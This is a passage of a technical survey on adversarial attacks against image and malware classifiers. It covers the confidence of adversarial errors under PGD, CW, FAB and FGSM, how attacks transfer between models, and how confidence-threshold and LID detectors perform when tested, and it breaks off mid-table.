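In the largest comparison of this kind, Grabinski and colleagues compared 71 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for models trained to resist l-infinity attacks, with models of the same architectures trained without adversarial examples or extra data. They attacked the models with PGD and with Square Attack, which stops once the label flips.

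Under PGD, the standard models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were on average more confident in their wrong predictions than in their right ones. The robust models made fewer errors and were less confident in them. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for two pairs of CIFAR-10 networks. The AUC is the probability that a correct prediction has higher confidence than an error. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence does not help distinguish correct predictions from errors, and a value near 0 means that errors almost always have the higher confidence.

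| Network | Clean images | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, standard | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| PreActResNet-18, robust | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| WideResNet-28-10, standard | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The standard PreActResNet-18 was more confident in an error under PGD than in a correct prediction about nine times out of ten. Under Square Attack, the same network was usually less confident in its errors than in its correct predictions. Robust models have a large advantage over standard models under PGD but a small one under Square Attack, and Grabinski and colleagues argue from this that robust models overfit to the gradient-based attacks used in their training.

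The stopping rule may explain part of this contrast. An attack that stops when the label flips leaves the image near the boundary on any model, so even a standard model will have low confidence in the resulting errors. PGD run for all its steps moves the image much farther past the boundary on a standard model. The two attacks differ both in where they stop and in whether they use gradients, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Running PGD on the standard models and stopping at the first error would help separate them.

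The errors in this study also include images that the models misclassified without any attack. One robust WideResNet-28-10 had a clean accuracy of 89.7% and a robust accuracy of 59.5%, so these images made up about a quarter of its errors under attack. Its standard counterpart's accuracy fell from 95.1% to zero, so they made up only about 5% of its errors. The averages therefore include different proportions of such images, though this alone could hardly raise the AUC from 0.09 to 0.96.

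Grabinski and colleagues report an average calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.67 for standard CIFAR-10 models on clean images. This can't be a typical gap, because the models are highly confident and right about 95% of the time. It might be the largest gap in any confidence band, which their general formula also allows. The paper's AUC values don't depend on this figure.

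Architecture also affects confidence. Two designs had unusually low confidence in both right and wrong predictions, with or without adversarial training. One normalises its features and final-layer weights, and the other combines three pretrained networks. Smaller logits alone could explain the low confidence, because they lower PGD's final confidence without moving the decision boundary.

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) seems to show the opposite for robust models. On adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, successful adversarial examples were fewer but generally had high confidence. The paper also tracks the class probabilities along the attack direction for ten images from CIFAR-10 and ten from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The attack was PGD-Conf, a version of PGD that maximises confidence, with 1,000 steps and an l-infinity budget of 0.03. The predicted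 class usually changed along this direction, sometimes only beyond the budget, and confidence was high for the old class before the change and for the new class after it.

Where two classes tie, neither can have a probability above 0.5, so the confidence must have dipped and recovered quickly. Those networks therefore behave less like model B, whose confidence stays low over a wide stretch around the boundary. The two studies are compatible, because a robust model can be less confident than its standard counterpart and still be very confident. They also used different attack objectives, and an attack that maximizes the confidence of the error will reach higher confidences than one that only lowers the true class's probability. The studies support describing robust models' errors as less confident than a standard model's, but not as low-confidence in general.

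Even a small budget can produce confident errors on undefended models. Kalita and Singh compared clean images with images attacked by PGD at a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. Softmax confidence had an AUC of 0.37, meaning that the attacked image had the higher confidence in about 63% of the pairs.

### CW and PGD histograms from the same networks

In *Finite Gaussian Neurons*, Grezes (2023) plotted CW and PGD confidences for the same five networks. One was an ordinary network that recognises short spoken words, and the other four used modified neurons whose output fades to zero for inputs far from the training data. An attack counted as successful if it changed the predicted word and the new prediction had a confidence above 0.5.

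The histograms include failed attacks, so they don't show only the confidence of successful ones. Under CW, the two modified networks with the least retraining had the highest confidences but also the fewest successes. Grezes concludes that the attack had often failed to change the class, so the high confidences belong largely to correct answers. Grezes suggests separate histograms for attacks that left the class unchanged and for attacks that changed it without reaching the required confidence.

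A perfectly converged CW attack with κ = 0 ends in a tie between two classes, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would count as a failure on every recording. The printed formula omits κ, so it is unclear what lead the attack was set to reach. PGD took up to 50 steps, each one thirtieth of the budget, which is enough to reach the edge of the budget and keep adjusting. The histograms therefore can't show how much of the difference between the attacks comes from their objectives.

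*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gives clearer evidence because it varied kappa. CW examples had low confidence when kappa was 0 and could reach almost 100% at about 10, but the average confidence was highest at about 1,000. This is puzzling if CW always reaches the lead set by kappa, because with ten classes, a lead of 10 over every other class already guarantees a confidence of 0.9996. Either many of the attacks at 10 fell short of that lead, or other wrong classes received part of the probability.

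Stopping CW very early makes shortfalls more likely. In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their models with CW at κ = 0 for ten iterations, whereas Carlini's code uses 10,000 for each value of c. They call a perturbation that raises the loss without changing the label a "pseudo-attack".

Such failures are easy to mistake for strong attacks. On model A, a perturbation of 0.1 in the steepest direction cuts the true class's lead from 8 logits to 4, so the model still predicts the correct label, with confidence 0.98. In a histogram of confidence that omits the predicted labels, this image would look the same as a success in which the wrong class leads by 4 logits. The adversarial margin would distinguish them, because it is -4 for the failure and +4 for the success.

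### What the spread of a profile means

PGD's leads vary because images differ in boundary distance and slope. In the examples with evenly spread distances, model A's leads span 16 logits and model B's span 2.5. But model A's confidences are all between 0.98 and 1, while model B's range from 0.50 to 0.92, so a plot of confidences would make model A look uniform and model B look varied.

This compression also appears during real attacks. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, the confidence of examples made on the VGG-16 network jumped to 100% almost immediately, after which it could not be used to tell one step of the attack from the next. Plots of PGD results should therefore show the adversarial margin as well as the confidence.

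Differences in slope can widen the spread further. Two images with a clean lead of 8 logits and boundary distances of 0.2 and 0.4 have slopes of 40 and 20, so with a budget of 0.5 they end at leads of 12 and 2 logits. If both had a slope of 40, the leads would be 12 and 4. To separate the effect of slope from that of distance, an experimenter can divide PGD's final lead by epsilon - r, where r is the boundary distance estimated by a minimum-norm attack. This gives the average slope beyond the boundary, but it is unreliable when r is close to epsilon, because a small error in r then changes the quotient a lot.

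With CW, the chosen kappa sets the centre of the profile. A spread in the logit lead that kappa controls suggests poor convergence or a selection rule that ignores kappa. A spread in confidence alone is less informative, because with ten classes a lead of 2 logits over the runner-up allows any confidence between 0.45 and 0.88. Pooling runs with different values of kappa also widens the profile, but that width comes from the experimenter's choices, not the model.

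FAB's lead should be zero everywhere, so any spread in it comes from the solver or from later rounding. The slope magnifies these errors, so overshooting the boundary by 0.001 leaves a lead of 0.04 logits on model A and 0.005 on model B. The useful variation between images is in the distances, which are only upper bounds on the minimum distance, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) also notes. Running a different minimum-norm attack on the same images and keeping the smaller distance for each can tighten the bound. A narrow spike in the confidences is not evidence of how tight the bound is.

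### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison of attacks by confidence has to hold several things constant. The examples in the table show how much each can matter.

| Hold constant | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Model, including the scale of its logits | PGD ends at a lead of 12 logits on model A and 0.5 on model B |
| Images | one attack's average covers easy images and another's includes hard ones |
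| Norm | an l-infinity change of 8/255 can have an l2 size of 1.74 on CIFAR-10, over three times the usual l2 budget |
| Budget | CW with κ = 5 changes the image by 1.4 on model B, PGD by 0.5 |
| Stopping rule and returned image | PGD's lead on model A is 0.4 logits at the first error and 12 at the end |
| Treatment of failures | correct predictions with high confidence look like confident errors |

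Attacks run on the same starting images may succeed on different ones, so a comparison of their confidence can still be biased. For example, if model B's distances r are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the budget is 0.5, PGD succeeds on 50% of the images. CW at κ = 1 needs a distance of r + 0.2, so it reaches its requested lead within the budget on only 30%. PGD's median confidence is 0.78 over all its own successes but 0.85 over the images on which both attacks succeed. CW's confidence is 0.73 in either case. Restricting the comparison to shared successes removes one bias but leaves only the easier images, so a report should also give both attacks' success rates.

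The experimenter should decide how to treat failed attacks before looking at the results. Images that the model misclassified before the attack do not belong in the profile. The rest fall into three groups: those that kept the correct label, those that became misclassified without reaching a required lead, and those that met every condition. Reporting the number in each group lets a reader see whether a low average comes from weak successes or a high one from failed attacks.

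Even with equal budgets, the attacks end at different distances because FAB is designed to stop early. Plotting each image's adversarial margin against the size of its perturbation shows these differences. On a linear model, if all three attacks found the steepest direction, their points would lie on the same line, and the stopping rule would only determine how far along it they were. When one attack has a larger margin than another on the same image at the same distance, it has found a better direction.

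## Confidence and transfer to other models

An attacker who cannot inspect the target model can make adversarial examples on a similar source model and hope that they transfer, meaning that they also fool the target. Examples on the source model's decision boundary, such as those from FAB and from CW with κ = 0, rarely transfer. A larger lead for the wrong class on the source model usually helps, but it normally requires a larger perturbation, and many experiments cannot separate the effect of the lead from that of the perturbation's size.

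### Two boundaries in different places

Two networks that learned the same task have similar but not identical decision boundaries. Suppose the source is model A, the hypothetical standard model with slope 40 and boundary distance 0.2, and there are two possible target models, also with slope 40. The "shifted" model has the same steepest direction as model A, but its boundary is 0.05 farther away. The "tilted" model's boundary is 0.2 away in its own steepest direction, which is at 60 degrees to model A's. A step in model A's direction moves the image only half the step's length toward the tilted model's boundary, so the image reaches that boundary at a distance of 0.4.

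| Attack on model A | Distance | Lead on model A | Lead on shifted model | Lead on tilted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB, or CW with κ = 0 | 0.2 | 0 | -2 | -4 |
| CW with κ = 5 | 0.325 | 5 | 3 | -1.5 |
| PGD, budget 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 | 10 | 2 |

A negative lead means that the target model still gives the right label. In general, the example transfers if the lead on the source model exceeds

s(r_T / cos θ - r)

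where s and r are the source model's slope and boundary distance, r_T is the target model's boundary distance and θ is the angle between the two steepest directions. The lead must exceed 2 logits for the shifted model and 8 for the tilted one.

If boundaries only shifted between models, inwards as often as outwards, about half of the examples on the source model's boundary would transfer. Tilting makes transfer much less likely, because it always lengthens the path to the target model's boundary.

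*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) derives a guarantee on how many models an adversarial example fools. If γ is the margin of the attacker's target class and D is the average disagreement between models, the example fools at least a fraction 1 - 2D/γ² of the models. With D = 2, a margin of 4 guarantees 75% and a margin of 8 guarantees 94%. A larger margin strengthens the guarantee if D stays fixed, but an attack that gains margin by exploiting peculiarities of the source model may also increase D.

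### Raising kappa between two MNIST models

Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, and transferred CW examples from one to the other. They raised κ, the attack parameter that sets the logit lead, from 0 to 40. The transfer rate rose roughly linearly to nearly 100% at about κ = 20, then levelled off. When the target model was a defensively distilled network, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40.

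The distilled network's inflated logits do not explain this difference, because κ refers to the source model's logits, and the source was an ordinary network in both cases. Some of the distilled network's decision boundaries must have been farther away along the attack's path. This is consistent with the direct attacks, which also needed somewhat larger changes on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a defence make high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended model and show that these examples do not fool the defended one.

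Softmax confidence would have predicted these transfer results poorly. With ten classes, κ = 10 already guarantees a confidence of at least 0.9996. About half of the rise in transfer occurred above κ = 10, where confidence could increase by at most 0.0004.

*How the Softmax Output is Misleading* describes the same pattern on ImageNet, with examples made on VGG-16 and tested on ResNet-50. Transfer kept rising after the source model's confidence had reached 100%. It also rose under a second attack, which held the confidence near 60% by raising the logits of two wrong classes together. Some examples had a top logit of about 4,000, whereas no genuine image in the validation set exceeded about 52 on the same network. However, the attacks did not limit the perturbation, so the images also moved farther from the originals as transfer improved.

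### Gradient size, alignment and stability

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, write that fixed-budget attacks tend to transfer better than minimum-norm ones, but they take this from earlier work and illustrate it with a sketch. They used only fixed-budget attacks in their own experiments, so they did not compare the two kinds directly.

Their main contribution is an account of what else affects transfer. They treat the loss as linear near the image, so that an l2 attack with budget epsilon raises the target model's loss by

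epsilon · R · S

S is the length of the target model's loss gradient with respect to the input, and R is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. With the logit margin as the loss, PGD's example in the table raises the tilted model's margin by 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 10 logits, from -8 to 2. V measures how much the source model's loss at a given point varies when the attacker retrains the model on different samples. If V is large, the attack may exploit a weakness that exists only in one trained copy.

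The formula does not include the source model's slope. Multiplying model A's logits by 100 would raise PGD's lead on that model from 12 logits to 1,200, but the image would stay the same, and so would its effect on any other model. At a fixed budget, a more confident error on the source model helps transfer only if it comes from a direction that also works on the target model.

Demontis and colleagues tested transfer between models on handwritten eights and nines from MNIST. They trained each source and target model on separate sets of 5,900 digits, attacked 1,000 test digits with l2 budgets up to 5, and repeated the experiment ten times. The models were support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, neural networks and random forests, each in a simpler and a more complex version. The random forests served only as targets because they have no gradients for an attack to follow.

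Adversarial examples transferred better from simpler source models. The difference between the simple and complex versions had a p-value below 0.01 for every kind of source model, and 0.02 or less in a second experiment on Android malware, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to an app. Examples made on source models trained on a fifth of the digits transferred about as well as those made on models trained on all of them. Within each kind of model, the simpler version also had smaller gradients, so a perturbation of a given size changes its logits less. The attack therefore probably gained less confidence on the better sources.

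A target model can also be fragile for reasons that have little to do with the source model. One decision tree in a random forest tested whether a single pixel was above 0.002, and an attack that raised the pixel from 0 to 0.028 changed the tree's output. The l2 attacks change almost every pixel, so they often cross such thresholds. Random forests were much more robust to the malware attacks, which changed only a few features.

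### One stopping rule for four attacks

Li and colleagues varied the lead directly on their image-forensics networks by applying their minimum-lead rule to CW, PGD, I-FGSM (the fast gradient sign method repeated in small steps) and MI-FGSM (I-FGSM with momentum). Nearly every attack succeeded on the source model at every level of minimum lead, so the transfer rates at different levels cover almost the same 500 images.

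The table gives results for adversarial examples made on VGGnet and tested on BSnet, two networks trained to detect median filtering. Each cell gives the transfer rate and, in brackets, the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. A lower ratio means a larger perturbation.

| Attack | Required lead 0 | Required lead 12 | Required lead 12.5 | Required lead 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 8.4% (69.1) | 50.6% (54.6) | 70.1% (51.5) | 91.2% (48.1) |
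| PGD | 5.4% (67.5) | 55.0% (52.0) | 79.0% (48.9) | 94.6% (45.4) |
| I-FGSM | 27.2% (58.1) | 71.0% (47.9) | 88.2% (45.3) | 96.4% (42.5) |
| MI-FGSM | 27.2% (58.1) | 71.6% (47.8) | 88.6% (45.3) | 96.6% (42.7) |

PGD transfers poorly at a required lead of 0 because this version searches for a small budget and stops at the first success. Raising the required lead greatly improves transfer for all four attacks, but it also makes the perturbations much larger. CW's perturbation is about 11 times as large at a lead of 13 as at 0.

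The benefit varied with the task and the pair of networks. The next table gives the range across the four attacks, including results for a third network, BC+net.

| Source, target and task | Transfer at lead 0 | Highest lead | Transfer at highest lead | Image quality there (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSnet to BC+net, median filtering | 0–23% | 100 | 84–86% | 43–45 |
| VGGnet to BSnet, added noise | 1–11% | 20 | 80–92% | 45–50 |
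| VGGnet to BSnet, resizing | 0–2% | 19 | 52–64% | 29–32 |
| BSnet to BC+net, resizing | 0.4% | 100 | 80–84% | 32–34 |
| BSnet to BC+net, resizing, different training photographs | 1–2% | 400 | 17–40% | 31–34 |

Higher confidence did not always improve transfer. When attacks on BSnet were transferred to BC+net on the resizing task, CW's transfer rate fell from 85.2% to 80.4% as the required lead rose from 80 to 100. Li and colleagues suggest that the attack moved some images so far that they crossed the target model's boundary twice and were labelled correctly again. In the opposite direction, from BC+net to BSnet, the transfer rate never rose much above 20%, which they attribute to almost vanishing gradients.

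### Separating confidence from size

Li and colleagues' median-filtering table allows a rough comparison of three attacks at nearly equal image quality, about 48 decibels. I-FGSM transfers 71.0% of the time with a lead of 12, PGD 79.0% with 12.5 and CW 91.2% with 13. PGD's perturbation is slightly smaller than those of the other two, so perturbation size cannot explain the order.

An experiment on noise detection separates the two more clearly. The source and target models were both BSnet, trained on different photograph collections. At a required lead of 30, CW transferred 78.0% of the time at 49.4 decibels, while I-FGSM transferred only 54.4% of the time at 44.8 decibels, although its perturbation was about 1.7 times as large. At a required lead of 40, CW reached 95.4% at 45.5 decibels. For these networks, the lead on the source model gave information about transfer that the size of the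 perturbation did not. However, the comparison is between different attacks, which move images in different directions, and the required lead is only a minimum.

Perturbation size seems to matter more in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study of four commercial image-recognition services. Across attack algorithms, the l2 size of the perturbation had a correlation above 0.8 with the services' error rate, compared with at most 0.41 for l-infinity size. CW with κ = 0 and DeepFool, which both stop near the boundary, were among the worst at transferring. The study also tried changing every pixel value by 0.1, randomly up or down, and redrawing the changes up to 1,000 times until the source model made an error. These images, made without gradients, caused errors on 16.5% to 39.1% of attempts, depending on the service, more than many gradient-based attacks with the same l-infinity budget.

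The same study found that the logit lead on the source model did not reliably predict transfer (p = 0.303), but the gap between the top two softmax probabilities did (p = 0.002). Raising κ from 60 to 200 left the transfer rate to Amazon's service unchanged and produced fewer successful examples on the source model.

This result is compatible with the MNIST result, though it seems to be the reverse. Carlini and Wagner varied κ on one source model, so all their logits were on the same scale. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* pooled examples from many source models with different logit scales. Its lowest κ is also well above the value at which the MNIST curve flattened. The softmax gap mainly separates examples near the decision boundary, which also have the smallest perturbations, from the rest. The analysis of the gap did not control for perturbation size, so its result may partly reflect size.

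Differences between images can also make source confidence predict transfer. Under PGD with a budget of 0.5, an image with a boundary distance of 0.1 reaches a lead of 16 logits on model A, and one with a distance of 0.4 reaches 4. If these images have the same boundary distances on the tilted model, the first example transfers and the second does not. Source confidence then predicts transfer perfectly at a fixed perturbation size, but only because it is higher for the image that is easier to attack. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* provides some evidence for this, as images that the source model misclassified before the attack transferred better.

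### Stronger attacks that transfer less

PGD is the stronger attack on the source model, but the one-step FGSM transferred better in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*. The comparison is not quite fair, because FGSM's perturbations have a larger l2 norm at the same l-infinity budget.

In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found the same order for malware detection. They trained a small neural network to imitate a random forest, attacked the network and tested the examples on the forest. FGSM caused an error rate of at most 52.9% on the forest, and PGD at most 45.2%. At equal l-infinity budgets, PGD's changes were on average 21% smaller in l2 than FGSM's.

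Their results at eight budgets allow a closer match in size. FGSM's l2 size is proportional to its budget, so PGD with a budget of 0.20 makes changes about 3% larger than FGSM with a budget of 0.15. PGD still had a lower error rate, 45.2% against 52.9% for FGSM. The difference is smaller when the changes are smaller. PGD at 0.10 had an error rate of 36.2%, while FGSM at 0.075, with slightly smaller changes, had 38.9%. Size therefore explains only part of FGSM's advantage.

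Alevcan and colleagues conclude that PGD overfits the source model. This is hard to check because their published ratios of target to source success imply a source success rate of about 66% for both attacks at every budget, but their text says the rate rises with the budget. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) offers a similar explanation for source models trained to imitate a target. Such a source model matches the target's gradient near the original image, which is all a one-step attack uses, but its boundaries differ from the target's farther away, where PGD moves the image.

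Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, give the clearest case of an error specific to one model. They made two sets of examples with the same l-infinity budget of 16/255, one using ordinary targeted PGD and the other using an attack designed to avoid fooling separately trained copies of the network. On the source model, the PGD set produced the requested label 100% of the time and the other set 98.1%, so success on that model hardly distinguishes them.

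Small random changes to the images, such as shifts and rotations, did distinguish them. The ordinary examples kept the requested label 95.1% of the time, while the others kept it 3.9% of the time and mostly returned to the original label. Crawford and colleagues found that examples that barely affect other copies of the network also arise without special design, making up a sizable share of ordinary PGD's successes at small budgets. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise reports that transfer drops substantially under stricter tests, including a budget of 4/255, even when success on the source model stays high.

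### Robust models as sources

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that at a fixed budget, adversarial examples made on robust models transfer better than those made on standard models, even though robust models are generally less confident in their errors. They attacked standard and adversarially trained versions of four ImageNet architectures with a budget of 16/255 and tested the examples on 16 larger models. The table shows the target models' average accuracy, where lower values mean better transfer.

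| Source model | Standard target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no significant link between a source model's robustness and how well its adversarial examples transfer. It ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robust accuracy and tested one from each tenth of the ranking. The correlations lay between -0.5 and 0.5, and with ten models a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance. The study compared defended models with one another, so it does not contradict Awad and colleagues' comparison of defended and standard models.

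None of the studies by Awad and colleagues, Crawford and colleagues, and Alevcan and colleagues compares the source model's confidence with transfer at matched perturbation sizes. Their results show that neither success on the source model nor a strong attack on it guarantees transfer at a given budget. They don't show whether a larger lead makes transfer more likely when the source model, image and perturbation size are the same. An experimenter could test this by running several attacks on each image, scaling every perturbation to the same l2 length and checking whether the one with the largest lead transfers most often.

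Even a clear average effect might be little help in predicting how a single example will behave. According to *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), Katzir and Elovici showed in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular example will fool an unseen model. This matters to an attacker who has only one attempt, or for whom a failed attempt has serious consequences.

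## Detectors and rejection rules tested at one confidence level

A classifier can reject inputs that look suspicious instead of labelling them. The simplest rule rejects every input for which the classifier's confidence is below a threshold, while other detectors compute a score from the network's hidden layers. Researchers have often tested such defences with CW at κ = 0, but a detector that catches those examples may miss adversarial examples with higher confidence.

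### Rejecting inputs with low confidence

The defender sets the threshold by choosing what share of clean images the classifier may reject, which is the false-positive rate. On the standard CIFAR-10 network that Ullah and Khojasteh measured, the top logit led the second by less than 3.9 for a tenth of the clean images. With ten classes, a lead of 3.9 corresponds to a confidence between 0.85 and 0.98, so a rule with a 10% false-positive rate would have its threshold in that range.

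Examples from FAB and from CW with κ = 0 have a confidence of at most about 0.5, so any threshold well above that rejects nearly all of them on any model. The table shows the effect of a threshold of 0.8 on the two hypothetical models, with an l2 budget of 0.5 for PGD.

| Input | Model A (standard) | Model B (robust) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.9997, accepted | 0.881, accepted |
| FAB, or CW with κ = 0 | 0.50, rejected | 0.50, rejected |
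| PGD | 0.99999, accepted | 0.62, rejected |

An attacker who knows the rejection rule must cross the decision boundary and then continue until the confidence reaches the threshold. If the boundary is at distance r and the threshold corresponds to a lead of τ logits, the total distance is r + τ/s, where s is the slope of the lead with distance. A threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of 1.4 logits, which raises the distance from 0.2 to 0.235 on model A and from 0.4 to 0.68 on model B.

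The clean image also has to pass the threshold τ. Its lead on a linear model is s × r, so τ can be at most s × r, and the attacker has to move the image a distance of at most 2r. This maximum is 0.4 on model A, so no threshold that accepts the clean image can stop an attack with a budget of 0.5. On model B the maximum is 0.8, and any threshold between 0.62 and 0.88 accepts the clean image and stops this attack.

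*Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Pang, Du and colleagues, 2018) measured how well a confidence threshold detects adversarial examples on standard networks. The table gives the AUC, which here is the probability that a clean image has higher confidence than an adversarial example. BIM is another name for I-FGSM and is nearly the same as PGD.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
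| CW, ordinary version | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| CW, κ = 10 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| FGSM (one step) | 0.797 | 0.715 |
| BIM | 0.889 | 0.000 |

The ordinary version of CW presumably used κ = 0. Raising κ to 10 made an almost perfect detector rank practically every adversarial example above the clean images. BIM, a fixed-budget attack, had the same effect on CIFAR-10. But on MNIST the threshold still caught most of BIM's examples, so fixed-budget attacks do not always produce confident errors.

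An AUC of zero at κ = 10 is surprisingly low. On Ullah and Khojasteh's network, more than half of the clean images have leads above 10 logits, so they would probably rank above such examples. Clean images may have had smaller leads on Pang and colleagues' networks, or the attack may have produced leads well above 10.

### Counting only the errors that get through

Robust accuracy counts every misclassified image as a failure, but a rejection rule makes some of those errors harmless. Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, therefore count only errors that the classifier accepts. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls a measure of this kind the failure rate:

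failure rate = images with an accepted wrong prediction / images attacked

If an attack causes errors on 40 of 100 images and the rule rejects 30 of those 40, the failure rate is 10%. If the rule accepts the other 60 images, dividing by the number of accepted images instead would give 14%. That figure would rise whenever the rule rejected another correct answer, even though it had accepted no more errors.

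A classifier that rejects everything has a failure rate of zero, so the failure rate is only useful together with the share of clean images that the classifier accepts and classifies correctly. A success-fail curve plots these two rates against each other as the rejection threshold varies.

A test of a confidence threshold has to use an attack that seeks high-confidence errors. With a threshold of 0.8 on model A, FAB would give a failure rate of zero, as would PGD with small steps stopped at its first error, but PGD run to the end produces errors above the threshold. Goodfellow recommends that the attacker prefer the more confident of two errors, and uses a procedure called MaxConfidence from a 2018 paper with Yao Qin and David Berthelot. Wu and colleagues apply the same principle by running PGD once for each wrong class, raising that class's probability as far as possible within the budget,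 and keeping the most confident error.

As Goodfellow notes, this attacker does not need to know the threshold for a single image if the threshold is at least one half. A wrong class with a probability above one half must be the model's prediction. If the threshold is below one half, the model may still correctly classify the image with the highest wrong-class probability. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the attacker has two candidate images. In the first, the wrong class has a probability of 0.48 and the true class 0.52. In the second, a wrong class has 0.40, the true class 0.35 and a third class 0.25. The model misclassifies only the second image, but an attacker who maximises the wrong class's probability would pick the first.

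Goodfellow's report is mainly about attack bundling, which means running several attacks on each image and keeping that image's best result. If two attacks fool the model on different halves of the images, the model's error rate is 50% under each attack but 100% under the bundle. Papers that report only the strongest single attack would understate the error rate in such a case.

With a rejection rule, a bundle of attacks has to keep attacking images that are already misclassified but whose confidence is still below the threshold. APGD in torchattacks stops attacking these images too early, because its restarts rerun only the images that no earlier run has fooled. On an MNIST model with an l-infinity budget of 0.3, Goodfellow bundled PGD runs of 40 and 1,000 steps with random noise. This bundle was only slightly stronger than the 1,000-step run alone, and adding restarts strengthened it further.

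### Thresholds on a robust model

Wu and colleagues tested confidence thresholds on Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network, which was trained with an l-infinity budget of about 0.03. They attacked 1,000 images that the network classified correctly, using ten random starts and 100 steps per run. The table shows the failure rates, and its last row is for a standard network.

| Budget | No rejection | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.99 |
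|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 9% | 3.8% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 26.8% | 16.0% |
| 0.010, standard network | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 98.9% |

On the robust network, a threshold of 0.90 removed four fifths of the errors at the smallest budget but only a seventh at the largest. It also rejected 10% to 13% of the clean images, and the 0.99 threshold rejected about a quarter of them. On the standard network, no threshold made any real difference.

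The linear formula predicts this pattern, because requiring a lead of τ logits has the same effect as shrinking the attacker's budget by τ/s. In the table, a threshold of 0.90 at a budget of 0.020 gives about the same failure rate as no threshold at 0.015. At a budget of 0.030, the same threshold has the effect of reducing the budget by only about 0.004. A standard model has a steep slope s, so τ/s is tiny.

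Wu and colleagues also prove that robust training limits confident errors more tightly than barely wrong ones. If a wrong class has a probability of at least p, the true class has at most 1 - p, so the cross-entropy is at least -ln(1 - p). Let C be the average over all images of the highest cross-entropy within the budget. By Markov's inequality, the share of images with such an error is at most

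C / (-ln(1 - p))

With C = 1, at most 22% of images can have an error with a confidence of 0.99, and at most 43% can have one with a confidence of 0.9. At a confidence of 0.5, the limit is 144%, which is above 100% and so excludes nothing. Calculating these limits requires the true worst-case loss, and an attack can only give a lower bound on that loss.

The number of confident errors that one attack finds cannot give an upper limit on how many exist. In a separate test at a budget of 0.030, Wu and colleagues used a modified CW attack, which found errors with a confidence of at least 0.9 on 26 of 300 images for the robust network and on 277 for the standard one. From the 26, they conclude with 90% probability that at most 18.7% of images have such errors on the robust network. But their PGD attack found them on 29.7% of images, as the table shows.

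The low confidence of errors on this network can also help to correct them. Wu and colleagues searched around each input for the most confident prediction and used that label instead. With a budget and search radius of 0.010, 352 of 9,000 targeted attacks changed the label, and the search restored the right one in 94 of them. It also introduced an error in 27 of the 8,648 cases where the attack had failed. The attacks raised confidence in the target label but did not account for the search, and attacks that did would probably leave fewer errors that the search could correct. Later training methods, such as confidence-calibrated adversarial training, try to make confidence thresholds useful at larger budgets.

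### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Other detectors look for signs that an input is unusual, however confident the prediction is. In 2018, Xingjun Ma and colleagues proposed local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which compares the distances from an input to its k nearest neighbours in a batch of clean images:

LID = -1 / [ (1/k) · sum over i of ln(r_i / r_k) ]

Here r_i is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour, measured between the network's activations rather than pixels. LID is 1.4 if the geometric mean of the distances is half of r_k, and 9.5 if it is 0.9 of r_k. A high value means the neighbours are all about equally far away. Ma and colleagues found higher values for adversarial examples than for clean images, and trained a logistic regression on the values from every layer to tell them apart. They used κ = 0 for all their CW examples.

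They also tried an attack that lowered LID while changing the label, and it never succeeded. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attribute this failure to the gradient, which is computed from the distances to the current nearest neighbours. Other images become the nearest neighbours as the input moves, so the gradient is a poor guide.

Athalye and colleagues had much more success when they ignored the detector and made high-confidence examples within an l-infinity distance of 0.015. These examples reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of clean images. Ma and colleagues had presented LID as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence, so this result mainly refutes the idea that a high LID is typical of all adversarial examples.

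In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested whether training the detector on confident examples would fix the problem, with 1,000 images from each dataset. They trained one detector for each value of κ and another on all five values together. The table gives the share of CW examples that each detector caught.

| κ | CIFAR-10, same κ | CIFAR-10, all κ | MNIST, same κ | MNIST, all κ |
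|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 45% | 59% | 45% |
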